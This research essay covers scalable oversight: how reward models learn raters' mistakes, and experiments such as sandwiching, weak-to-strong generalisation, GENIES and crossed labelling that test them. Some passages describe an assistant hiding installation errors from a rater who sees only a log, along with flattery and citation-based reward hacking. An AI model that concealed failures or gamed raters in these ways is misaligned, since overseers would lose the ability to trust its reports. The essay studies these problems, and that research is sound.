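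*Search Arena* (2025) provides evidence from more ordinary use, analysing users' choices between answers from language models that search the web. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more likely to win (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that someone has to check the citations to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that preference data collection usually skips this check because it is expensive.

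People do not always make this mistake. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, found that supporting citations helped an answer (0.155) and irrelevant ones hurt it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. The bad citations in these studies may have been easier to spot than those in *Search Arena*. A random source is often plainly off topic, while many irrelevant citations in *Search Arena* came from related sources or subtly misstated what a source said. If so, the errors are concentrated in the cases that are hardest to judge, as in the example of the convincing answer.

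Raters may not notice when they cannot judge a response. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and that dense answers hid contradictions and factual errors from them. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels showing an argument's supposed source biased people's judgements, and people were about equally confident whether or not the argument contained a fallacy. A developer who discarded ratings from unconfident raters would therefore keep many of the mistakes.

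Replacing human raters with language models doesn't reliably solve the problem. The language models in that study were less influenced by source labels, but they were highly confident even about fallacious arguments. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges preferred flattering responses about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

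Raters can also make mistakes because part of the work is hidden from them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses an AI assistant that installs software while a rater sees only the log. If an installation fails, the assistant can let the error message appear in the log or suppress it. When the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried or failed and suppressed the error.

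Suppose that not trying is worth 0 points, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure −5. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, the log appears to be worth

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5.

The rater therefore prefers the hidden failure to the visible one, even though the hidden failure is 3 points worse. They would prefer the visible failure only if they put the chance of a concealed failure above 40%. The rater always chooses the log with the higher expected value, and a reward model that learned this rule perfectly would teach the assistant to suppress errors.

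Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation as behaviour that scores better with raters and makes them overestimate the result more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the assistant gives up some real value so that raters will underestimate the result less. For example, a rater might assume that an empty log means no work was done, and so reward an assistant for printing a long record that nobody wants to read.

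Lang and colleagues prove that training on such feedback can go wrong only through deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that each outcome always produces the same log. If the behaviour that looks best to raters is not the best, it must involve at least one of these compared with the best behaviour. The proof assumes that raters choose sensibly given their beliefs, which Lang and colleagues regard as optimistic.

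A developer who knew what raters believed could try to correct for those beliefs. If raters praised a robot hand because they thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, the developer could treat the praise as praise for grasping. Lang and colleagues tested this in simulations of the software example and a similar one. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in all four cases, while a version that took the raters' beliefs into account found it in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck.

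The correction can fail even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the raters' beliefs. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose raters consider both equally likely and their choices imply that the log is worth 6 points. They might value both kinds of success at 6, or they might value ordinary success at 2 and success with errors suppressed at 10. An assistant trained on the second set of values would suppress errors whenever it could.

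Lang and Forré show that this ambiguity disappears if the raters' beliefs about what they see vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The easy pairs in the convincing-answer example don't meet this condition. Raters believe each response is either both correct and convincing or neither, so their labels determine only the sum *a* + *b*. If the training data also included answers that raters could recognise as correct despite clumsy presentation, comparing these with answers that were neither correct nor convincing would determine *a* by itself.

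## Which experiments could test reward models on cases raters cannot judge?

Researchers test reward models on cases that the experimenter can judge but the raters who supply the training labels cannot. These cases stand in for pairs that nobody can judge, where accuracy can't be measured because there are no correct verdicts to compare with the model's choices. The results so far are mixed. In one collection of shifts between training and test data, a reward model trained on Python programming tasks chose the better response to 84% of questions about US history, but on 6 of the 15 hardest shifts, even the best method did about as well as guessing or worse. When large reward models were trained on a much weaker model's labels, they recovered only about a tenth of the accuracy that better labels would have given them.

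### Lay raters checked by experts

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight on tasks where a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts, an approach researchers call sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the procedure. Non-experts try to get the model to do the task reliably, without help from experts or expert writing. Once they are satisfied, experts review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under expert supervision. If the non-experts failed, the researchers change the technique and start again. They want a technique that non-experts can get right on the first attempt, since no expert could correct them on a task too hard for experts.

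In Bowman and colleagues' own, simpler experiment, participants answered four-option questions while chatting with a language model from Anthropic. Some questions came from MMLU, a benchmark based on school, university and professional exams. Others concerned stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
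| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat the model alone by about ten points, but these figures cover only eight of the ten participants. The researchers removed one person from each task who had scored above 80% without help, because the design requires people without the necessary skill. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do on a task beyond human judgement. Confidence was a poor guide to correctness. When the participants' combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions.

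Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) obtained a less encouraging result in *Confirmation bias*. They gave each of 192 people four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. People scored about 55% by themselves and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answer.

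The participants did worst when the model's original answer was wrong, which is when oversight mattered most. They chose the correct answer in only 72 of these 192 cases (37.5%), below the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had argued for the correct answer during the conversation. If the participants' answers became training labels, their errors would cluster on the questions the model got wrong, and a reward model could learn to repeat them.

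Reading arguments for both answers before the conversation helped people when the model was wrong, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier exam data. Participants who had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have had longer conversations about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, but it stops helping once the model knows everything the person does.

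Neither study trained a reward model. A researcher could extend the design by training one on the labels of assisted non-experts and comparing its choices with the experts'. More recent work has instead extended sandwiching to open-ended tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts describe software they want a language model to build, and an expert who was not involved evaluates the result. Such methods remain largely experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight protocols in production.

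### Raters denied time or information

An experimenter can also restrict capable raters so that they can't judge. The five-minute limit on the story questions did this, since reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes. Wen and colleagues used similar limits when they measured how often evaluators approved wrong answers.

A researcher could have people compare responses with little time or with the sources hidden, then train a reward model on their labels. The same people would later judge a separate set of pairs twice, once under the same restrictions and once with enough time and the sources available. For the pairs where their verdict changed, the researcher would check which verdict the reward model's scores matched, to see whether it had learned the restricted judgements or the careful ones. Some verdicts would change by chance, so the researcher should also have people repeat the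 restricted judgement to measure how often this happens.

This design has an advantage over sandwiching because the same people give both verdicts, so their tastes stay roughly the same. In sandwiching, the experts may differ from the lay raters in taste as well as knowledge.

A hurried rater is still an imperfect substitute for one who lacks the expertise to judge. Someone who has read a third of a story knows they haven't finished it, while someone who misunderstands a proof may believe they have followed every step. The researcher also has to hide the information from the raters but not from the models. Chandna and colleagues found that the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues hid it from both.

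### Outcomes that arrive later

Sometimes nobody can judge which response is better until later events show it. A researcher could train a reward model on raters' choices between two forecasts or two repair plans, then score the reward model once the outcomes are known. If the outcomes occur after the language model's training data ends, the language model can't have learned them from that data.

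GENIES, a collection of tests by Clymer and colleagues, includes a similar dataset. It pairs comments from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds, and labels the one with more upvotes as the winner. A student who checked samples from seven GENIES datasets agreed with about 94% of the labels on average, but with only 61% of the labels on these pairs. The winner is therefore hard to predict by reading the comments. But upvotes show which argument readers liked more, and that may be the worse argument.

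Real outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose the better of two treatment plans cures 70% of patients and the worse one cures 50%. If one patient follows each plan, there is a 35% chance that only the patient on the better plan recovers and a 15% chance that only the patient on the worse plan does. When only one of the two recovers, it is the patient on the better plan 70% of the time, so a reward model that always ranked the plans correctly would score only 70% on these pairs. The researcher would need many pairs to distinguish a good reward model from a mediocre one.

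People also usually follow only one of the plans they compare, so the result of the other stays unknown. Forecasts avoid this problem because an experimenter can check both against the same event. Outcomes are therefore most useful when they arrive quickly and the experimenter can observe them for both responses.

### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

A researcher can train a reward model on problems that raters can judge and test it on harder problems with known answers. In one test, Clymer and colleagues trained Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on easy pattern puzzles. It then chose the correct answer to much harder puzzles 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

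Most other evidence comes from models that write answers. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) found that training helped most when the training and test problems were similarly difficult. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on the easiest of five difficulty levels scored 52.0% on the hardest, while one trained on the hardest scored 94.5% on the easiest. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of training on hard problems, because the easiest level is easier for any model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found limited transfer in both directions, and on some datasets training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones.

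Reward models may transfer better, because recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) notes that work on training evaluators with easy problems relies on this assumption. The assumption is most plausible for problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as puzzles, and less plausible for a long argument with one subtle mistake.

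An easy-to-hard test can also miss the most important failure, which is preferring a convincing wrong answer to a correct one. In the convincing-answer example, the reward model that copied the raters failed only when the wrong answer was more convincing, so it will pass if the correct answers to the hard problems also look better. A researcher should therefore choose wrong answers that have fooled people. The training labels should also include some of the raters' real mistakes, since a developer can't be sure of removing them all.

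### Weak models as raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced them with small language models. The design is the one that Le and colleagues later used, in which a larger student learns from the labels of a small teacher, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. They summarised the result as

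gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 75% and the student scores 61.5%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. The strongest student recovered about 25% with the weakest teacher, and nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training penalty to favor the student's own confident predictions over the teacher's labels.

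Reward models did much worse. Burns and colleagues used the comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT, and students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training the student first on the text of the responses, without preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the total to 30–40%, but finding that moment requires the correct labels, which the experiment assumes a developer doesn't have. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped in chess but made no difference for reward models.

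The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, agreeing with the teachers more often than the teachers were right. When student and teacher differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they should have been better able to learn them.

The "correct" labels in the reward-model experiment were human raters' choices, so the experiment tested whether a large student model could recover ordinary raters' preferences from a small teacher model's imperfect imitation of them. If a wrong answer convinced the raters, the experiment counted it as correct. A student that closed the whole performance gap would have matched a model trained on human labels, but this would not have shown that it could do better than the humans. Le and colleagues also found that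 a student's gain over its teacher may not carry over to other datasets.

### Sixty-nine shifts under one standard

GENIES collects 69 tests of this general kind. Each is a shift between one dataset for training and another for testing. Each example has two responses, one of which follows the instruction better. Clymer and colleagues sorted the shifts into eight categories.

| Category | Example |
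|---|---|
| Skill | Train on Python, test on US history |
| Response quality | Train on pairs of poor responses, test on pairs of better ones |
| Difficulty | Train on easy puzzles, test on hard ones |
| Similarity to pretraining data | Train on ordinary instructions, test on artificial puzzles |
| Encoding | Train on English, test on Spanish |
| Context | Train on maths questions, test on fiction about someone good at maths |
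| Unwanted personas | Train on ordinary instructions, test on ones that offer a bribe to disobey |
| Spurious cues | Train where the better response is shorter, test where it is longer |

The first six categories contain "extreme" shifts, which make the test very different from the training data. The last two contain "probing" shifts, designed to expose a particular wrong rule the model might have learned.

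A low score on a shift could mean that the model learned the wrong rule or that it can't do the task at all. To separate these, Clymer and colleagues define elicitation as

elicitation = *S* / *T*,

where *S* is the model's accuracy on the test data after training only on the other dataset, and *T* is its accuracy when the researchers train it on examples like those in the test. For the shift from Python to US history, *S* was 84% and elicitation was 87%, so *T* was about 97%. The measure doesn't subtract what guessing would achieve. A model that guessed on the history questions would still have an elicitation of about 52%.

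The LLaMA model did well on many of the extreme shifts but much worse on the probing ones. It preferred plainly disobedient responses when the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. When an instruction asked for a wrong answer, it still favoured accurate answers. Across all the shifts, it chose the instruction-following response 66% of the time and the response that was more predictable to the original language model 70% of the time. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but not on the probing ones, so good results on the extreme shifts gave a misleading picture of what the models had learned.

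Clymer and colleagues then selected 15 varied shifts on which standard fine-tuning did badly and tried seven training methods on them. Several of these methods search the language model's internal activity for a pattern that distinguishes good responses from bad ones. The researchers measured each method's improvement over the least-surprising-response policy as a share of *T*. The improvement was 12% for the best method and 4% for standard fine-tuning, and would have been 48% if a method had used the model's full ability. Even the best method was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 shifts. Its lead over standard fine-tuning may also be partly an artefact of choosing shifts on which standard fine-tuning was already known to do badly.

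These models were from 2023 and had at most 30 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about current reward models. But the same shifts tended to be hard for models of different sizes. Results for the largest model had a correlation of 0.74 with those for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.95 with those for a 13-billion-parameter model.

GENIES labels every pair by the same fixed standard, obeying the instruction. A model that scores 10% on test pairs where the longer response is better has probably learned to prefer short responses. But as with any fixed-label test, the score doesn't measure how well the model would serve people who judge by a different rule. Measuring that would require a second set of labels for the same pairs.

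### Training where raters agree and testing where they don't

Crossed labelling provides the second set. Combined with sandwiching, it gives a direct test of what a reward model learns from raters who can judge only some of its training topics:

1. At least two lay raters and two experts label the same pairs under the same instructions.
2. The researcher trains a reward model only on pairs where all four choose the same response, and sets some of these pairs aside.
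3. The researcher checks that the model does well on the pairs set aside.
4. The model then chooses between the responses in disagreement pairs, where both experts prefer one response and both lay raters prefer the other. The researcher scores its choices against each group.

The training labels fit the lay raters' rule and the experts' rule equally well, so the model's choices on pairs where the two groups disagree show which rule it came closer to learning. Its rates of agreement with the two groups on these pairs add up to 100%, because each choice matches exactly one group.

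| Agreement with experts on disagreement pairs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Near 100% | The model responds to the qualities that experts recognise |
| Near 50% | It follows each group on some pairs, it follows some other rule, or the disagreements are mostly noise |
| Near 0% | It learned the lay raters' shortcut, although no training label required it |

Noise can produce a middling score because some pairs will divide the groups by accident. Suppose everyone has the same favourite in each pair but chooses it only 80% of the time. The chance that both experts choose one response and both lay raters the other is

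2 × 0.8² × 0.2² ≈ 5.1%.

Experts and lay raters will sometimes disagree by accident on pairs where both groups tend to favour the same response. The experts will have chosen the shared favourite in half of these pairs. If accidental disagreements make up half of all disagreement pairs, a model that follows the experts perfectly on the other half will score 75% by the experts' labels rather than 100%, and a model that follows the lay raters there will score 25% rather than zero. Having new raters from both groups label the disagreement pairs, and keeping only the pairs where the groups split the same way again, would reduce accidental disagreements to about 0.1% of all pairs.

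A score near zero could also mean that the model cannot recognise what the experts see. To check, the researcher can train another copy on the experts' labels for some of the disagreement pairs and test it on the rest. If that copy also fails, the original model's failure is weak evidence of which rule it would have learned if it could recognise what they see.

It also matters why the groups disagree. The experts may have noticed an error, or they may just like technical language. Showing the lay raters the experts' evidence and asking them to choose again would help distinguish these cases. If the lay raters switch, they probably couldn't judge the pair before. If they understand the evidence and still prefer their original choice, the groups differ in preference, and the experts' verdict is no more correct than theirs. Some raters may switch just because an expert told them to, so the evidence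 should be something they can check themselves, such as a failed calculation or a passage from the cited source.

No published study appears to have run this whole protocol with human raters, but suitable data exist. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 preference pairs. Two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers labelled each pair. If each group agreed internally but disagreed with the other on only 5% of the pairs, about 520 pairs would still be available for testing. The standard error of the model's score would then be at most 2.2 percentage points.

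Researchers have used such data to ask related questions. *ResponseRank* tests reward models against the majority vote of all four annotators, which hides any split between experts and crowdworkers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trained a reward model on MultiPref's combined labels and examined how strongly it favoured one response when annotators agreed or disagreed, but did not compare crowdworkers with experts. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) studied how annotator agreement on the training pairs affects reward models for Reddit summaries.

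The closest experiment uses artificial disagreements. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) prepared 12 datasets of two-option questions and labeled each dataset twice, once correctly and once with systematic mistakes. For sums, the mistaken labels mark an answer as correct if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned language models to give the correct answer when the prompt contained the name Alice and the mistaken one when it contained Bob.

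They then used Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions to train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter, in prompts containing Bob. The best type of probe recovered 75% of the gap between following Bob's labels and following the correct ones. Excluding two datasets where the gap was too small to measure reliably, recovery ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on the best datasets. In another test, limited to questions where Alice and Bob disagreed, probes trained on Alice's answers still tracked the correct answers in Bob's prompts.

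This is encouraging evidence that a model's internal activity can reveal a correct answer that its output doesn't give. But the fine-tuning had taught these models the correct labels as well as the mistaken ones. In the protocol with human raters, the reward model would never be trained on the experts' side of a disagreement, so it would have to recognise the better response without that training.

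### From stand-ins to cases nobody can judge

A reward model could pass all of these tests and still fail on pairs that no human can judge. One reason is that experts may make different mistakes from lay raters. A lay rater may be impressed by jargon that an expert sees through, while an expert may rely on an assumption shared by everyone in the field or miss an error buried in a million lines of code. A training method that overcomes lay raters' mistakes may do nothing about experts' mistakes.

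The mistakes of weak models are an even less certain guide. Burns and colleagues point out that their large models had not been pretrained to imitate small ones, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Future models may therefore copy human mistakes more easily than the large models copied those of small models, which would make the results too optimistic. The finding that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes might not hold with human teachers.

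The most serious difficulty is that the experts' answers may have been in the language model's pretraining data. Burns and colleagues think questions like some of theirs very probably appeared in their models' training data. If so, a small amount of training may be enough to bring out what the model has already learned. Nobody has written down the answers to questions no human can answer, so a model would have to work them out another way.

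For the same reason, tests that experts grade cannot distinguish a reward model that picks the correct response from one that predicts what experts would say. Both score 100% as long as the experts are right. This is the human simulator problem again, with an expert in place of a lay rater. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could do well on every task in GENIES by imitating human judgement.

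Some evidence suggests that a strong model's ability to learn from weak labels doesn't depend entirely on having seen the answers in pretraining. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a stronger model pretrained on unlabeled images. The stronger model became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. People can classify these pictures easily, though, so the experiment doesn't test questions that are too hard for humans.

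It is also sometimes possible to measure accuracy when no single person knows the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* considers tasks that cross several specialities, where an expert in one of them can't identify the correct option but can rule out a wrong one. Suppose a question has *K* options, one of them correct, and an expert rules out one of the wrong options at random. If the reward model's favourite is the option ruled out in a share *s* of the questions, then

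accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *s*.

With four options and *s* = 10%, the model's estimated accuracy is 70%, and nobody has to identify a correct answer to calculate it. The estimate will be too high if experts mostly rule out obviously wrong options, because the reward model will usually avoid those too. The method also still requires someone who can recognise at least some of the wrong options.

Defenders of stand-ins can reply that a test can be useful without guaranteeing success. If a training method reproduces lay raters' mistakes on questions where experts can catch them, developers have little reason to trust it where nobody can. Clymer and colleagues compare their tests to wind tunnels, which let engineers find faults in an aircraft part before it flies. This argument seems to justify rejecting methods that fail, but it supports trusting those that pass only to the extent that the stand-ins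 have different weaknesses.

Suppose a bad method has a 50% chance of passing any one test. If the tests are independent, it has about a 3% chance of passing all five. But if the method works by imitating experts, and experts score every test, it may pass all five, and a sixth test of that kind would add little evidence. The table compares the designs on the two points that matter most here.

| Stand-in | Do the training labels contain real human mistakes? | Can the answers be missing from pretraining? |
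|---|---|---|
| Lay raters checked by experts | Yes | Only if the experts judge new material |
| Hurried or uninformed raters | Yes | Only if the material is new |
| Later outcomes | Yes | Yes, if they occur after pretraining |
| Easy to hard | Usually not | Only if the problems are new |
| Weak models | No | Only if the task is new |

Later outcomes are best on both points, but they are slow to arrive and noisy. Weak models can provide as many labels as researchers want, so researchers can use them to discard poor methods before paying people to test the rest.

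Most of these tests also measure average accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, which is too lenient for a reward model that will be used in reinforcement learning. Training against the reward model favours responses it overrates, including kinds that never appeared in the test. Clymer and colleagues warn that a reward model used this way has to generalise well in the worst case, and Burns and colleagues leave the question to future work. A stricter version of any of these tests would train a language model against the reward model and have the experts judge the language model's responses.
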